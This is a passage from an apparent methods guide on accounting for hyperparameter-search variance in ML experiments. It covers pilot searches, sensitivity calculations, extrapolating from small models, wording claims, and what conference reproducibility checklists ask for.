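The last two rows have the same standard error, but five searches give a narrower interval because they estimate the search variance better. When the formula leaves a choice, it is therefore better to do more searches with fewer runs after each.

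### What a pilot can tell

With three pilot searches, the estimate of the search variance is as imprecise as the Greek study's estimate of training noise from three seeds. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to 6.3 times it. With two searches, it runs from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. If the best number of runs per search is estimated at 24 from three pilot searches, the true value could be anywhere from 4 to 47. The researcher also has to subtract the run noise, $\sigma_R^2/m$, from the variance of the search averages, and with so few searches the result can easily be negative.

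A pilot can reveal a large search effect. If two searches differ by 3 points after enough retraining to remove the run noise, the standard deviation between searches is probably at least 0.9 points. Close agreement is much weaker evidence that the effect is small. Even if the standard deviation is 0.7 points, two searches will differ by less than 0.2 points about 16% of the time.

A researcher who can run only three searches should probably skip the separate pilot, guess a ratio between 1 and 10, and include all three searches in the final average, because being somewhat off the best number of runs makes little difference.

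### Shorter searches

The formula holds the length of the search fixed. Shortening the search to repeat it more often can change both the average score and the variance of the scores. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that the variance depends on the number of trials.

In the earlier example, with shortfalls spread evenly between 0 and 12 points and no noise, the winner of a 20-trial search has an average accuracy of 85.4%, and the winner of a 5-trial search averages 84.0%. Splitting 20 trials into four 5-trial searches therefore lowers the expected accuracy by 1.4 points. The estimate is also less precise. The winners of 5-trial searches have a standard deviation of 1.69 points, so an average of four has a standard error of 0.85, compared with a standard deviation of 0.54 for a single 20-trial search. However, running four searches makes it possible to measure the spread between winners,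 which can't be done with only one.

A short search can be the right thing to evaluate if users will tune just as briefly. The AutoML Benchmark, a standard test of programs that choose and tune models automatically, gives each program one or four hours. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* argues for shorter limits, partly because some users need to retrain often, and evaluates 11 programs on 104 tasks. A ranking under a short limit may not hold at four hours, so the claim should include the limit, as in "after a 5-trial random search, A scored higher than B".

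### Models too expensive to train twice

When a single training run uses the whole budget, researchers cannot measure the search variance at full size, but they can study the question on smaller models. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. They compared two positions for the normalization layers using 1,535 small models in total, which took about as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters.

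They advise using a few well-separated sizes, two to fit the trend and a third, larger one to check it. The trend is reliable near the sizes tested but not far beyond them. They fitted several scaling laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes. The laws agreed near the data but disagreed widely about the loss that very large models would approach. The normalization comparison had the same problem. Normalization after each block appeared to win eventually, at sizes they had not tested, if each design had its own limiting loss, but normalization before each block stayed ahead if both had the same limit. A claim based on small models should therefore state the range of sizes tested and not extend beyond it.

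Lourie and colleagues also derive how to divide a budget between model sizes. The smallest size gets the most trials because its trials take almost no compute. Tuning error matters less for sizes in the middle of the range, which have the least influence on the extrapolated line. The researchers have not yet tested this plan in an experiment, and they expect research on training data, as opposed to model design, to need different methods.

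Another option is to fix the hyperparameters in advance, using values from smaller models or other tasks, and do no tuning at full size. If the researcher records them before seeing any results, there is no selection bias and no search variance to estimate. The claim is then about the method with those defaults and could be misleading about the tuned method, as the large gap between default and tuned scores in the JumpStart experiments showed. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* says that every hyperparameter held fixed adds a caveat to the conclusion. In its example, a comparison of networks with different numbers of hidden layers is fair only if the experimenter tunes the learning rate separately for each.

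Giving the baseline equal tuning can take only a modest search. Hu and colleagues, whose models had up to 3.1 billion parameters, ran separate learning-rate sweeps for their own method and its two main competitors. To compare versions of their method, they tried three learning rates per version on the smallest model, and the middle rate performed best every time. A best result at either end would have suggested that the range was too narrow. However, they used the same value for all these methods for a second learning rate, which applies to the parameters that AdamW trains, and this is a caveat in Google's sense.

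### How much search variance would overturn the result

Someone who has run one search per method can't estimate the search variance, but can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose method A beats method B by $\Delta$ points, and let $\mathrm{SE}_0$ be the standard error of that gain from test items and seeds. If both methods have the same search variance, the full standard error is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_0^2+2\sigma_H^2}$. The gain stops being significant at the 5% level when 1.96 times this exceeds $\Delta$, which happens when the standard deviation between searches is above

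$$\sigma_H^{*}=\sqrt{\frac12\left[\left(\frac{\Delta}{1.96}\right)^2-\mathrm{SE}_0^2\right]}.$$

If the expression in square brackets is negative, the gain was not significant to begin with.

Take a gain of 1 point, measured on 20,000 test reviews with ten seeds per method. Using the earlier figures, the paired item variance is 0.025 and the seeds add 2 × 0.25/10 = 0.05, so $\mathrm{SE}_0$ is 0.27 points. By the usual calculation, the gain is nearly four standard errors from zero. But

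$$\sigma_H^{*}=\sqrt{\frac12\left(0.260-0.075\right)}\approx0.30\text{ points}.$$

The researcher then has to judge whether repeated searches would vary by less than 0.30 points. The standard deviation across seeds, measured here at 0.5 points, is a useful comparison. If searches add about as much variance as initial weights, as Bouthillier and colleagues found on average, the search standard deviation is near 0.5 and the gain is not significant. Two equally good pipelines would then differ by 1 point or more in about 19% of such comparisons.

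| Test data and seeds | $\mathrm{SE}_0$ | Limit for a 1-point gain | Limit for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 reviews, one model each, seeds ignored | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| 20,000 reviews, ten seeds each | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The last row shows that with one search per method, a gain has to be at least 2.8 times the standard deviation between searches, however much test data there is. In the first row, the limit applies to seed and search variation combined, so almost any amount of that variation would overturn the 1-point result.

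If a result fails this calculation, the experiment can't separate the two methods, which is not evidence that B is better. A result that passes could still come from a badly tuned baseline, because the formula allows for luck in each search but not for a systematic disadvantage. Such disadvantages can be large. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the 16-bit storage described earlier raised AdamW's loss by 0.08 to 0.15 nats, while their own method beat tuned Muon by only about 0.013 nats.

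### Wording the claim

The table lists the options for the review study, with the number of training runs each would add to the original 20.

| Option | Extra runs | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the interval and publish the log | 0 | Accuracy of this model | Seeds and search |
| Regroup a random-search log | 0 | Spread between shorter searches | New development data |
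| Sensitivity calculation | 0 | Search variance the claim can tolerate | The actual search variance |
| Retrain the winner with new seeds and splits | 10 | Accuracy of this configuration | Search |
| Five searches, four runs after each | 100 | Accuracy of the pipeline with a 20-trial search | Other search spaces |

For a claim about a trained model, the paper could say:

> The released classifier labels 85.0% of the 2,000 test reviews correctly (95% interval 83.4% to 86.6%). The interval accounts only for the choice of test reviews. We selected the classifier from 20 random-search trials using development data and did not repeat the search.

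A claim about a method needs the number and length of the searches:

> Method A scored 1.0 point higher than method B on average (95% interval −0.3 to 2.3) over five independent 20-trial searches per method, with four training runs after each search. We therefore cannot say which method is better after this amount of tuning.

The interval in the second sentence comes from the review study's invented variances. Under the same assumptions, an observed gain of 1 point would become significant with about seven searches per method. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend highlighting every method in a results table that falls within the significance bounds of the best one, instead of bolding only the top score.

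### What conferences ask for

Most conference checklists ask authors to describe their hyperparameter search. None of those below explicitly asks whether the error bars include it.

NeurIPS (2026) comes close, since it asks how the authors chose their hyperparameters and wants this information in the paper or the supplement. The item on error bars keeps the wording described earlier and does not list a new search among its examples, although an author could read "overall run" to include one. In a third item, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed ones. Authors may answer "no" to the question on error bars if they explain why, for example that calculating them would have taken too much compute.

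Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, writes that the NeurIPS question expanded in 2023 from error bars to "other information about the statistical significance", and that the detailed instructions followed in 2024. He calls this "statistics creep", though he considers the original question a reasonable way to check whether a result is stable. The additions made the question more precise about what an error bar means, but an author can follow all of them and still report an error bar that covers only variation across seeds.

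Language-processing conferences ask for more detail about tuning. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the bounds of each hyperparameter. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which authors fill in when they submit to the ACL conferences, asks for the results of hyperparameter searches, even those that were stopped early or did not lead to the best score. It also asks whether each result is a single run, an average or a maximum. To describe uncertainty, it suggests repeated seeds, an exact interval for proportions, and expected validation performance (the tuning curve of Dodge and colleagues). According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers include the completed checklist from that conference onward, so readers can see the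 answers.

Two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, ask researchers to report the number and range of values they tried for each hyperparameter and the criterion they used to choose among them. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2023) also includes an item on suitable significance tests. *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025), a completed form with the same wording, has "yes" beside each of these items and beside others on the number of runs and measures of variation. Those answers can be accurate even if the researchers ran their hyperparameter search only once. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* guidance for 2026 requires the values tried only for the highest of three reproducibility ratings, and its list for experiments has no item on error bars.

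The NeurIPS form leaves room for one or two sentences of justification after each answer. For the review study, the justification under the item on error bars could read: "The interval reflects the choice of test reviews. We ran the hyperparameter search once, so the interval does not include variation between searches."
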